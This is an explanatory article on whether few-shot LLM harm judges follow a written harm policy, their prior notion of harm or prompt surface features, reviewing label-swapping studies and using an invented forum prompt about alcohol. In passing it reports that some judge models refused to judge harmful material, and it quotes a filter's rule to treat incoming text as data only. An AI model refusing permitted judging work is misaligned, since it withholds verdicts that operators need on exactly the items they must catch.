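# Do few-shot harm judges follow the concept of harm or the format of the prompt?

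## How a prompt turns a language model into a harm judge

A harm judge is a language model prompted to label requests or replies as harmful or not. The model is usually a general-purpose one. A prompt of about a page turns it into a judge by supplying a definition of harm, the labels to choose from and often a few labeled examples. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, therefore count each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge. They paired 37 models with five prompt designs and found that the best design depended heavily on the model.

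Developers use judges to score safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of risky requests. According to *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), the usual judges are general models given a judge prompt and guardrail models trained for the task. According to Alloula, Licini and colleagues in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), safety has no answer key that a program could check, so evaluation at scale depends almost entirely on judges. For the same reason, developers can use a judge's verdicts as feedback when they train a model to behave safely. A third use is content moderation on online platforms. The older method, described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), is to label thousands of posts under a policy and train a classifier on them, without giving the classifier the policy itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take both the policy and the post as input,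 so a gaming forum could start screening for posts about cheating by writing a rule. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. According to Neumann, Turk and colleagues in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026), language models are not yet widely deployed as independent moderators because of cost, bias and weaker performance outside English.

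### In-context learning

A prompt turns a language model into a harm judge through in-context learning, in which the model does a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set by training. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The zero-shot prompt held only an instruction. The one-shot prompt added one worked example, or demonstration, and the few-shot prompt added as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of the questions correctly zero-shot, 68.0 per cent one-shot and 71.2 per cent few-shot. The demonstrations helped, but GPT-3 had most of the ability without them.

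*A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) gives the formal version. Let x be the text to classify, Y the set of permitted answers and C the demonstrations (a judge's prompt adds its written definition to these). The prediction is the permitted answer with the highest probability:

ŷ = the y in Y that maximises P(y | C, x)

This determines which answer the model gives, but doesn't explain what in C or x made that answer probable. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises patterns from its training. The difference is large for a harm judge, which could learn a forum's particular rule from the prompt, or could recognise the task as safety classification and apply the notion of safety it already had.

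### A judge prompt, part by part

An online forum might forbid any mention of alcohol, in addition to the usual harms. Such rules exist. Alloula and colleagues note that a request about alcohol counts as unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries but is unremarkable elsewhere, and OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announces a ready-made judge policy on age-restricted goods. To judge a member's new question about home brewing, the forum's operator might write the following prompt, invented for illustration.

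```
Decide whether the last post breaks the rules of this forum.

Rule: A post is UNSAFE if it helps someone to hurt people or break
the law, or if it mentions alcohol in any way, even neutrally.
Every other post is SAFE.

Post: How do I open my neighbour's lock without a key?
Label: UNSAFE

Post: How do I oil a stiff lock?
Label: SAFE

Post: Which red wine goes with roast lamb?
Label: UNSAFE

Post: How long does a leg of lamb take to roast?
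Label: SAFE

Post: What temperature should my home-brewed ale ferment at?
Label:
```

The passage that begins with "Rule" is the supplied definition. Prompts in practical use have longer definitions. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that stops coding agents from leaking sensitive data, has a 106-line policy file with eight categories of content, criteria for allowing, blocking or referring an item, and 12 examples. It also includes an instruction, missing from the forum's prompt, to treat the incoming text only as material to classify and never to obey commands inside it.

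The label names SAFE and UNSAFE make up the label space, the set of answers the judge may give. A designer can change the labels without changing the rule. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses one safety policy with two label spaces, safe or unsafe and a scale from 1 to 5. Alloula and colleagues rewrote their judge prompt so that the same categories led to the answers A and B, with no mention of safety. These letters are neutral labels, which have no meaning for the task beyond what the prompt assigns them.

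The demonstrations come next, four posts with their labels. The rule that connects the posts to the labels is the input-label mapping. In the prompt above, each UNSAFE post is paired with a SAFE one on the same subject, which is meant to show what separates the two labels. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's guardrail model of the same name, recommends something similar for adapting the model to a new policy: two to four examples per category, including safe ones that are easy to mistake for unsafe ones. How much a model learns from the mapping is uncertain, since *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that random labels reduced accuracy only slightly.

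Every prompt also has an order and a layout. In this prompt, the example labels alternate and the last one is SAFE. The layout consists of the "Post" and "Label" lines, the blank lines between blocks, and the rule's position at the top. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) instead repeats the whole instruction in every block and orders the examples randomly. Alloula and colleagues put the demonstrations before the task in the experiments that used them.

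The text to be judged comes last, with its label left blank. If the model's probabilities are available, a program can compare those of the permitted labels and choose the more probable one, as *Easier to Judge than to Find* does. Llama Guard uses the probability of the first word-piece it produces, which gives a graded score as well as a verdict. For many commercial models, probabilities are unavailable, so the program has to find the label in the model's written output.

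That second method loses some verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber asked for an explanation and a verdict in JSON, a simple data format, and dropped seven of their 37 models, mostly very small ones, because fewer than 90 per cent of their replies followed this format. Some of the remaining models answered "somewhat_similar" when the only options were similar and not similar. Several, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, occasionally refused to judge harmful material. Refusals are more worrying than badly formatted answers because they remove verdicts on the items a harm judge is meant to catch. Alloula and colleagues leave unreadable answers out of their scores and discard any evaluation in which these make up 2 per cent or more of the total.

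### Four things a verdict can follow

The question of whether a judge follows the concept of harm or the format of the prompt has at least four possible answers, because it involves two concepts of harm and two pieces of text, the prompt and the post.

Two concepts of harm can affect a judge's verdicts: the definition supplied in the prompt and the prior concept, which the model brings from training. The two can differ widely even for a familiar word. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, list datasets that variously define toxicity as attacks on identity, disruptive behaviour in online games and speech against protected groups. One prior concept can hardly match all of these. To elicit the prior concept, they asked nine models questions such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" and measured how close each answer came to each dataset's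 definition. Models whose answers came closer also labelled that dataset more accurately, with a partial correlation of 0.41 over 54 pairs of model and dataset. This association is moderate, and a model's account of its own concept may be a poor guide to its verdicts. Still, the association would be hard to explain if the supplied definition alone determined the labels.

A prompt's surface features are those a designer could change without changing the task, such as the order of the examples, the punctuation and the capitals. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a Spotify paper on moderation by prompt, cites experiments in which replacing paragraphs with bullet points alone changed a model's performance. The tone, length and vocabulary of the judged text are surface features too. *Who Judges the Judges?* cites an audit in which the style of a reply changed how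 often judges missed harm.

These influences favour different labels for the home-brewing question. Under the supplied definition it is UNSAFE, because ale is alcohol and even a neutral mention breaks the rule. Under the prior concept of harm it is almost certainly SAFE. Llama Guard's list of risks includes alcohol only where a statement encourages or helps people to make, pass on or consume it illegally, which a hobbyist's question about fermentation does not do. The surface of the post also favours SAFE, because it is a calm, practical question with no alarming words. The surface of the prompt does not clearly favour either label, because the nearest demonstration by position is the lamb post, labelled SAFE, and the nearest by subject is the wine post, labelled UNSAFE.

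A SAFE verdict means the judge has not applied the rule, but it is not enough to determine what the judge followed instead. Alloula and colleagues split judging into two steps, working out what a text is about and then applying the policy to it, and a judge can fail at either. A post about "alky", their example of a made-up slang word for alcohol, might pass because the model does not recognize the word. "Ale" is unlikely to pass for that reason. An UNSAFE verdict does not prove that the judge used the rule, since it could have matched ale to wine instead. Taking the wine post out of the prompt would remove that possibility.

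Most test items cannot separate the influences. For example, a post that asks how to climb into a neighbour's house unseen is UNSAFE under the rule and under any prior concept of harm a model is likely to have. Its wording is also suspicious, and the demonstration it most resembles, the one about the neighbour's lock, is labelled UNSAFE. A request for a soup recipe is SAFE on every count. A judge can label such items correctly whichever influence is at work. Alloula and colleagues found that removing the safety definition from the prompt changed average accuracy by no more than 0.02 across 13 judges and three datasets. They suggest that the definition largely agreed with what the models had learnt in training. Judges that ignored the definition and judges that followed it faithfully would both produce this result, because they would give the same labels on items where the definition and training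 agree.

### Measuring a judge's errors

Suppose the forum tests its judge on 200 posts that moderators have labelled under the policy, 80 as UNSAFE and 120 as SAFE.

| | Judge answers UNSAFE | Judge answers SAFE | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UNSAFE under the policy | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| SAFE under the policy | 6 | 114 | 120 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the moderators' labels, here 68 plus 114 out of 200, or 91 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of safe posts that the judge flags, 6 out of 120, or 5 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of unsafe posts that it fails to flag, 12 out of 80, or 15 per cent. If a judge leans towards one label, one of these error rates rises and the other falls, even when accuracy stays the same.

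F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are unsafe (68 out of 74, or 0.92), and recall is the share of unsafe posts that the judge flags (68 out of 80, or 0.85). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.88 here. It is low if either one is low, and it does not count the 114 safe posts that the judge correctly did not flag.

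Suppose that ten of the 80 unsafe posts are harmless mentions of alcohol, like the home-brewing question, and that the judge labelled all ten safe. Its accuracy is still 91 per cent, even though it never applied the alcohol rule. A judge that always applied the rule, but was otherwise the same, would have scored 96 per cent. On a test set with no such posts, the two judges would have the same accuracy.

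The flip rate gets at this more directly, because it compares a judge with itself. It is the share of items whose verdict changes when one part of the prompt changes:

flip rate = items with different verdicts under prompts A and B ÷ all items

The operator could delete the alcohol clause and the wine example and run the 200 posts again. If the judge had been relying on its prior concept of harm, no verdicts would change and the flip rate would be zero. If it had followed the rule, it would now pass the ten alcohol posts, a flip rate of 5 per cent. The operator wants those flips, but other flips can introduce errors. If a new layout corrects eight verdicts and makes eight others wrong, the flip rate is 8 per cent but accuracy does not change. Casanova and colleagues therefore measure the two directions separately, with a rescue rate (the share of wrong verdicts that a new prompt corrects)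 and a corruption rate (the share of correct verdicts that it makes wrong).

Some verdicts change even when the prompt does not, and the rate at which they flip between identical runs is the noise floor. Biskupski and Kleber ran 12 models five times with each of three prompts, with the randomness setting at zero, and agreement between runs was only 95.54 per cent for the least stable combination of model and prompt. Noise of that size could nearly explain a flip rate of 5 per cent over 200 posts, but it could not plausibly explain ten flips out of ten on the alcohol posts, so the operator should count those separately.

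## Do models learn from the labels on the examples?

Suppose the forum's operator mistakenly labels the question about opening a neighbour's lock SAFE and the one about oiling a lock UNSAFE. A judge that learns the rule from its examples should then give worse verdicts, while one that uses them only to recognise the task should give much the same verdicts as before. Researchers have run such tests since 2022 with three kinds of altered labels. Random labels carry no information about the rule, swapped labels reverse it, and neutral labels such as A and B remove any hint from the label names. Most of the tests use general classification tasks, often including hate speech, and prompts without a full written policy, so they apply to harm judges only indirectly.

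### Random labels

The debate began with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, which tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) to GPT-3. It used two scoring methods with each model, for a total of 12 set-ups. The direct method picks the label that is most probable given the text, while the channel method picks the label that makes the text most probable. Each prompt normally contained 16 demonstrations. The paper ran most set-ups on 26 datasets, but ran the two largest models on six. The standard prompts had no instructions, so a demonstration from a hate-speech dataset was just a tweet followed by "hate" or "non-hate".

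Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even labels that were all wrong preserved 92 to 100 per cent of the improvement from demonstrations in three of the four cases tested. In the fourth, classification with the six-billion-weight model GPT-J, the wrong labels lowered the score by nearly 10 points. Further tests changed other parts of the demonstrations to find the source of the improvement.

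| Change to the demonstrations | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- |
| Random labels in place of correct ones | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Random labels, and unrelated news sentences in place of the example texts | A further 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Random English words in place of the real label names | A further 5 to 16 points lower with the direct method, 0 to 2 with the channel method |
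| Texts without labels, or labels without texts | Close to the score with no demonstrations, or below it |

The format of the demonstrations, with each text paired with a label, was especially important. Random news sentences with labels picked at random from the task's label set still gave MetaICL, a model with extra training in learning from demonstrations, 95 per cent of the classification gain that correct demonstrations gave. The paper's explanation is that a model already associates a positive review with the word "positive", and the demonstrations indicate which task to do. The method may therefore fail on a task if the training data doesn't contain the mapping from its texts to its labels. On the forum, demonstrations could then bring out an ordinary notion of harm but might not teach the alcohol rule.

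The result may not carry over to harm judges. In a two-label task, random labels are right about half the time, so eight of the 16 demonstrations would typically still be correct. The effect of random labels also varied between datasets, which the averages don't show. The paper names a few hate-speech datasets among the exceptions where random labels did noticeable damage. It classes seven of its 26 datasets as hate speech, although two of these are about attitudes to atheism and feminism. Finally, even with correct labels, several of the direct set-ups were hardly better than guessing on many datasets, so random labels could not have lowered their scores much there.

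### The cost of each wrong label

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) replied to the averages with two measures that can be calculated for each dataset. The first is sensitivity to label correctness. It is the slope β₁ of a straight line fitted to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × percentage of correct labels

With a slope of 0.5, accuracy falls by half a point for every percentage point of labels that become wrong. The second measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, is the share of the demonstrations' benefit that depends on correct labels:

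ratio = (score with correct labels − score with random labels) ÷ (score with correct labels − score with no demonstrations)

If a judge scores 80 with correct labels, 65 with random labels and 50 with no demonstrations, the ratio is (80 − 65) ÷ (80 − 50), or 0.5. Half of the benefit of the demonstrations came from correct labels, and half from everything else in them.

Over 17 classification datasets, the average slope was about 0.31. In a two-label task, going from correct to random labels makes about half of them wrong, so a slope of 0.31 implies a loss of roughly 15 points, far more than the 2.6 points in the earlier paper. The reply used accuracy instead of F1, slightly different prompts and, in this comparison, the direct method, which is how a judge normally works. The channel method reduced the sensitivity, as did a calibration technique that corrects a model's general preference for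 some labels.

The most sensitive dataset was a hate-speech one, with a slope of 0.815. On it, GPT-J's accuracy differed by as much as 80 points between demonstrations that were all correct and demonstrations that were all wrong. The model could have learned the mapping from the demonstrations, but repeating the most common label in the prompt could also produce this gap. Suppose that 90 per cent of the posts in a dataset are harmless. Most correct labels are then "non-hate", and most swapped labels are "hate". A model that simply repeated the most common label would score 90 per cent with correct labels and 10 per cent with swapped ones, without having learned anything about hate. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish this model from one that learned the swapped rule. The F1 score in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* is less affected by this problem because it averages over the labels,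 giving the rare one as much weight as the common one.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* also found that the models could hardly do most of the tasks with a slope below 0.1. Low sensitivity to wrong labels is therefore a sign of a robust judge only if the judge also does well with correct labels.

### Confidence can fall while verdicts stay the same

A judge might label a post UNSAFE with probability 0.95 when the example labels in its prompt are correct and 0.60 when they are random. The verdict is UNSAFE both times, so accuracy does not change. But a forum that removes only posts scoring above 0.9 would leave this post up with the random labels.

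Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, looked for such changes in LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, including hate speech. They measured log likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct label, averaged over the items. Random labels almost always lowered it when a model could do the task at all. On hate speech, the drop was 0.18 for the LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion weights, 0.24 for the 13 billion model and 0.34 for the 70 billion model. If these are natural logarithms, a drop of 0.34 would, for example, lower the probability of the correct label from 0.80 to 0.57.

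They give four reasons why the earlier paper saw so little effect. It did not measure probabilities. It mostly stopped at 16 demonstrations, while the damage from random labels grows with the number of demonstrations. Only one of its models had more than 20 billion weights, and larger models react more to the labels. Some of its scores may also have been close to what guessing would produce.

The same paper has probably the best evidence that a model can learn a new rule from labelled examples. Models had to identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message. The messages had never been public, so no model could have learned the rule in training. All but one of the models did better than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. This task is closer to the forum's alcohol rule than a test with familiar categories is, although writing style might be easier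 or harder to learn than a policy.

### Swapped labels

When labels are random, a model can still rely on what it learned in training, but swapped labels consistently contradict what it learned. A model that follows swapped labels completely should score far below chance against the true labels.

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran this test in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), using 16 demonstrations per label on several tasks, including the hate-speech dataset ETHOS. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent accuracy with correct labels to 22.5 per cent with swapped ones. It would have scored 9.7 per cent if it had reversed every verdict, so the reversal was large but incomplete. The original GPT-3 models fell only as far as chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31 per cent. Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM further trained on written instructions,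 did not fall below chance even when every label was wrong.

With neutral labels such as "foo" and "bar", a model has to work out from the demonstrations which word goes with which kind of text. The smallest Flan-PaLM, which is instruction-tuned, did 9.6 points better at this than the smallest PaLM. Instruction tuning thus seems to have made the model better at learning a mapping, but less likely to let that mapping override the ordinary meaning of a label name. Judges are usually instruction-tuned models with meaningful labels such as SAFE and UNSAFE, so Flan-PaLM resembles them more closely than PaLM does. On ETHOS with "foo" and "bar", two smaller OpenAI models stayed near chance, while code-davinci-002 scored above 80 per cent.

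Kossen and colleagues found that models of all sizes could move towards swapped labels, often predicting them better than chance. They therefore dispute the idea that small models ignore swapped labels and large ones overcome their training. But the predictions stayed less certain than with correct labels, and they levelled off before the prompt was full. Telling the models about the swap helped only at first. When the labels were A and B, the models learned either assignment about equally easily. Both assignments were harder to learn than the usual labels and easier than swapped ones, as one would expect if the difficulty comes from what the label names mean.

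Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, reached a much stronger conclusion, that models with 1 to 12 billion weights cannot learn swapped labels at all from a few demonstrations. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for eight models on eight tasks. The rate is the probability, with swapped demonstrations in the prompt, that

prediction = true label, and prediction = swapped label

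The swapped label is always different from the true one, so no prediction can match both, and the rate is zero by construction. A model would score zero whether it had learned the swapped rule perfectly or ignored the demonstrations. The paper's figures for ETHOS show the problem, since LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the true label on 53.7 per cent of items and the swapped label on the other 46.3 per cent. The rate must also be zero on the paper's tasks with three or four labels, because the permutation still gives every category a different label.

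The accuracy figures are still useful. These are the results on ETHOS, in per cent, scored against the true labels:

| Model | No examples | 8 correct examples | 8 swapped examples | Difference between correct and swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.3 | 78.1 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B base | 40.5 | 75.2 | 34.6 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B instruction-tuned | 30.2 | 73.0 | 35.9 | 37.1 |
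| Gemma-3-12B instruction-tuned | 62.8 | 75.1 | 43.1 | 32.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 67.8 | 72.4 | 56.2 | 16.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.4 | 66.8 | 53.7 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B instruction-tuned | 59.9 | 69.1 | 57.3 | 11.8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 41.0 | 68.4 | 59.4 | 9.0 |

Every model did worse with swapped labels than with correct ones, four of them by more than 30 points, so the labels clearly had an effect. Whether those four models learned the swapped rule is less clear, because three of them also scored below 50 per cent with no examples. The swap affected the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3.1-8B much less than the other version, a difference in the same direction as that between Flan-PaLM and PaLM.

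A single example with its label swapped raised the base LLaMA model's accuracy from 40.5 to 63.6 per cent, while a single correct example raised it only to 45.5. The smallest Gemma model scored 71.0 per cent with the swapped example and 42.5 with the correct one. A wrong example cannot teach the right rule better than a correct one. The most likely explanation is that these models favoured one label too heavily, and that seeing one example shifted the balance between the labels. The shift would depend on which label appeared in the prompt, regardless of the text it was attached to.

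Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, also found that small models respond to swapped labels. They repeated the 2022 tests on seven models with about 1 billion weights, including some built on alternatives to the transformer, the standard design for language models. Performance varied strongly with the share of correct labels, and when only a quarter or none were correct, adding more examples made it worse. In a separate test, they swapped the labels consistently and scored the models against the swapped answers. All seven did better with examples than without. This shows that the models moved towards the new rule, but a model that starts with a very low score can improve and still follow the rule less than half the time.

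### Newer tests

A judge's prompt also has a written definition, which can support the labels on the examples or contradict them. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested such conflicts on political texts. For each new text they retrieved the most similar labelled texts as demonstrations. They then swapped two of the label names without changing the texts or their order. For reports of political violence in Pakistan, they swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism".

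Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 score of 0.81 on these reports when the definitions and examples agreed. Swapping the two labels on the examples lowered the score to 0.40 without written definitions. Including the correct definitions raised it only to 0.43. When the definitions also changed to match the swapped examples, the model scored 0.79 against the swapped labels. Swapping two labels on the examples had a smaller effect on party manifestos, where the score fell only from 0.57 to 0.54 with the correct definitions present.

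Following the labels on similar examples does not require much understanding of a concept. Mishra and colleagues compared Mistral-7B, the smaller model in their study, with a simple program that chose the most common label among the retrieved texts. On the two datasets where retrieval helped most, the program achieved 74 to 93 per cent of the model's improvement from the demonstrations. If the forum's prompt included ten posts about brewing, all labelled UNSAFE, a judge could get the next one right in the same way, by choosing the most common label.

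*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tests an extreme case in which all eight examples have the same label. Six base models, which had no instruction tuning, labelled descriptions of animals as "dog" or "cat". When every example was labelled "cat", accuracy on the dog descriptions was at most 12 per cent, compared with 51 to 86 per cent with balanced, correct labels. Random labels reduced accuracy much less. In a version with four animals, accuracy was about 45 to 73 per cent with random labels and zero when all the labels were the same.

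A preference for the most common label does not fully explain this. When the examples had various nonsense labels such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", the models gave these words 42 to 67 per cent of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2 per cent. Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the demonstrations as the complete list of permitted answers. This fits the earlier finding that the label space matters even when the individual labels are wrong. The result may not apply fully to judges, whose prompts usually name the permitted labels and often use a chat format. Of the two instruction-tuned models tested in chat format, the Llama model had a smaller gap of 18 points, and the Qwen model behaved in the opposite way from the base models.

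Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three models with 3 to 4 billion weights and traced the effect of labels to attention heads, which move information between positions in the prompt. Heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example's text, such as positive or negative, to the position of the label that follows it. Heads in the upper layers then find the labels whose stored class matches that of the new text and copy them towards the output. When the researchers swapped the neutral labels "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, the answer reversed. In Qwen3-4B, the odds between the two labels changed by a factor of about 1,300.

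When the labels were meaningful words, such as the class names, part of the model's preference followed the meaning of those words and did not come from this mechanism. Both could therefore influence a judge at once. The mechanism also shows how learning from labels can depend on prior knowledge. The model must already represent the difference between the two kinds of text, and the demonstrations supply the names. A swapped-label test checks whether a model can use new names for familiar categories, whereas the alcohol rule moves the boundary between the categories.

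All three studies used models with no more than 70 billion weights, much smaller than the leading models of 2026. If larger models have continued to be more responsive to labels, the leading models should be more responsive than the ones studied. But they have also had far more instruction tuning, which made Flan-PaLM less responsive to swapped labels.

### Labels as evidence

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a theory that offers a natural explanation for why random labels have so little effect when swapped labels can reverse a verdict. Under this theory, a language model learns from documents that each keep to a topic or pattern, so it becomes good at inferring what the parts of a text have in common. Given a prompt with examples, it infers the concept they share and continues accordingly. They showed that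 small models trained on an artificial dataset learn in context in this way.

Bayesian inference weighs each hypothesis by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicts the evidence. For two hypotheses about the labels, the usual mapping and the swapped one, the rule is:

new odds = prior odds × (probability of the example's label under the usual mapping ÷ its probability under the swapped mapping)

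The second factor applies once for every example. Suppose a judge starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the usual meanings of SAFE and UNSAFE, and each swapped example counts 1.5 to 1 against them. After four swapped examples, the odds are still about 20 to 1 in favour of the usual meanings. After eight they are about 4 to 1, and after 11 about 1.1 to 1. The twelfth tips the odds towards the swapped meanings, because 1.5 to the power of 12 is about 130, more than 99. The verdict would then change quite suddenly, after a long run of examples that appeared to have no effect.

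Random labels, by contrast, mostly cancel out. If eight of the 16 are correct and eight are wrong, the odds go up by a factor of 1.5 eight times and down by the same factor eight times, ending where they began, at 99 to 1. Even with ten wrong labels and six correct ones, the odds are still about 20 to 1. They reverse only if at least 14 of the 16 labels are wrong, which happens by chance about once in 500 draws.

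This simple version needs a third hypothesis, that the labels are unrelated to the texts, to explain why random labels reduce a model's confidence. Suppose the usual mapping gives the expected label a probability of 0.6 and the other label 0.4, which could produce a ratio of 1.5 to 1. If the labels are unrelated to the texts, each has a probability of 0.5. One correct and one wrong label together have a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under the usual mapping and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the third hypothesis, so each such pair is slightly more likely if the labels are meaningless. The odds of the usual mapping against the third hypothesis fall by about 28 per cent after 16 balanced examples and by about 87 per cent after 100. The predicted probability of the expected label moves from 0.6 towards 0.5 but never goes below it, so the verdict does not change. Kossen and colleagues observed the same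 pattern. Confidence fell as random labels accumulated, while accuracy often hardly changed.

The theory explains other results less well. With enough swapped examples, a Bayesian learner should come to favour the swapped mapping, provided its prior gives that mapping some chance, yet the models' predictions levelled off. With the numbers above, the 32 demonstrations Flan-PaLM saw in a two-label task would have produced odds of more than 4,000 to 1 for the swapped mapping, so either its prior was far stronger than those numbers assume or it gave each example much less weight. Also, if the order of the examples is irrelevant, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not drift on average when it adds data drawn from those predictions. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert knowledge for statistical models, reports evidence that language models violate this condition,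 known as the martingale property.

Liu adds that nonsense labels match no sensible concept, so a Bayesian model should disregard them and go back to answering "dog". This objection seems weaker, because a prompt in which eight examples have answers such as "foo" and "vex" is good evidence that the ninth will have one too, even if it doesn't indicate which. A Bayesian model could well give "dog" almost no probability. Liu's stronger evidence is that the correct answer could be read from a model's intermediate layers before later layers replaced it. Even this may not refute the theory, which is about what a model predicts and not how each layer should contribute.

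### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two abilities. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations to identify a familiar task, then applies what it learned in training. This doesn't require correct labels. In task learning, the model uses the demonstrations to learn a new mapping from inputs to labels. When the labels are random, the model can use only task recognition. Neutral labels require task learning because their names don't show which category is which.

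In tests on GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, recognition alone gave results well above chance, but only learning improved with larger models and with more demonstrations. This accounts for much of the disagreement between the studies, because those with smaller models and fewer demonstrations mostly measured recognition, while those with larger models and longer prompts left more room for learning. The two abilities may also interfere with each other. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that they compete during training, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

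Recognition would probably be enough for the forum's judge to handle most posts, but for the home-brewing question the judge would need to either learn from the wine example or use the written rule.

### What it means when a judge ignores wrong labels

The 2022 paper found that format matters in one respect: demonstrations help only if they pair texts with labels. That pairing leads the model to do the task, but it does not determine which posts the model labels UNSAFE, since the layout is the same for every post. If the labels on the examples do not determine this either, the obvious remaining source is what the model learned in training.

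A judge that ignores wrong labels may therefore be applying a sound prior concept of harm. An operator who only checks whether random labels change the accuracy may not be able to tell it from a judge that relies on surface features of the prompt, for instance by repeating whichever label appears most often. The table shows what each would do on a test set that is half safe and half unsafe, where the policy agrees with the usual notion of harm.

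| Labels on the examples | Judge applies its prior concept | Judge learns the mapping | Judge repeats the commonest label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | High accuracy | High accuracy | 50 per cent |
| Random | High accuracy | Lower or unstable accuracy | 50 per cent |
| Swapped | High accuracy | Accuracy well below 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Neutral, with no explanation | About 50 per cent | High accuracy | 50 per cent |

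Real judges mix these behaviours, as the ETHOS results suggest, but the table shows why the score with correct labels has to be read first. A judge that scores 90 per cent with correct labels and 88 with random ones is barely affected by the change, and neither is one that scores 52 and 51. Only the first judge's scores show that it can identify some harm without having learned to from the labels.

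Whether a judge should ignore labels depends on the policy. If the operator mislabels the lock-picking question by accident, a judge that keeps to its prior concept protects the forum from the mistake. But the same judge would pass the home-brewing question no matter how many wine and beer posts the operator labelled UNSAFE. Its verdicts would not be following the format of the prompt in either case. To test whether format affects the verdicts, the operator has to change the layout or order of the examples while keeping the texts, labels and definition the same.

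## Choosing the examples for a harm judge

The forum's operator has a written rule and could use it without examples. Labelled examples take moderators' time, lengthen every prompt and can contain mistakes, so they are worth adding only if they improve the verdicts enough. Whether they do depends on how many there are, which posts the operator picks, and what the UNSAFE posts have in common besides being unsafe.

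### Whether to include examples

The most direct test on harm judges comes from Alloula and colleagues. Ten of their 13 judges were general models, ranging from Cohere's Tiny Aya, with 3 billion weights, to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The other three were safety classifiers. The judges labelled items from three datasets:

- MultilingualPrompts has 779 requests in Arabic, French, Japanese and Korean. Its safe requests closely resemble unsafe ones.
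- NovelPrompts has 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2025, which is later than most of the judges' training data.
- Sorry-Bench has model replies to unsafe requests, and a reply counts as unsafe if it complies. The researchers used a random 1,000.

They added two to four examples to the prompt, drawn at random but with both labels represented. In one condition the labels were correct and in another they were swapped. These are the mean F1 scores, always measured against the human labels:

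| Examples in the prompt | MultilingualPrompts | NovelPrompts | Sorry-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Correct labels | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Swapped labels | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

On the first two datasets, correct examples added 0.02 or 0.03, and swapped examples still did slightly better than no examples. Alloula and colleagues conclude that examples barely affect judging, even when they are misleading.

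Sorry-Bench doesn't fit that conclusion well. Even correct examples lowered the score there, and swapping their labels lowered it by another 0.08. The paper attributes the drop to a few judges (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Tiny Aya, Command A and Command R) that were also the least accurate. But those four are a large minority of the judges in the Sorry-Bench analysis, which includes only ten of the 13 because the other three gave too many unusable answers. If the average covers those ten and the other six did not change, the swap must have lowered these four judges' scores by an average of about 0.20. The task in Sorry-Bench is also less familiar. Every request is unsafe, so the judge has to look past the subject and decide whether the reply complied. A prior concept of harm may help less with that, in which case the judge would rely more on the examples.

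Judges that changed many verdicts when given correct examples also tended to change many when given swapped ones, so an operator can't count on finding a judge that learns from good examples and ignores bad ones.

Casanova and colleagues found similarly small benefits on five toxicity datasets. Their nine models averaged 80.3 per cent accuracy when the prompt only named the task. Adding four random examples, two with each label, raised this to 81.5 per cent. Adding the dataset's own definition alone instead raised it to 82.0 per cent, and adding both gave 81.6 per cent.

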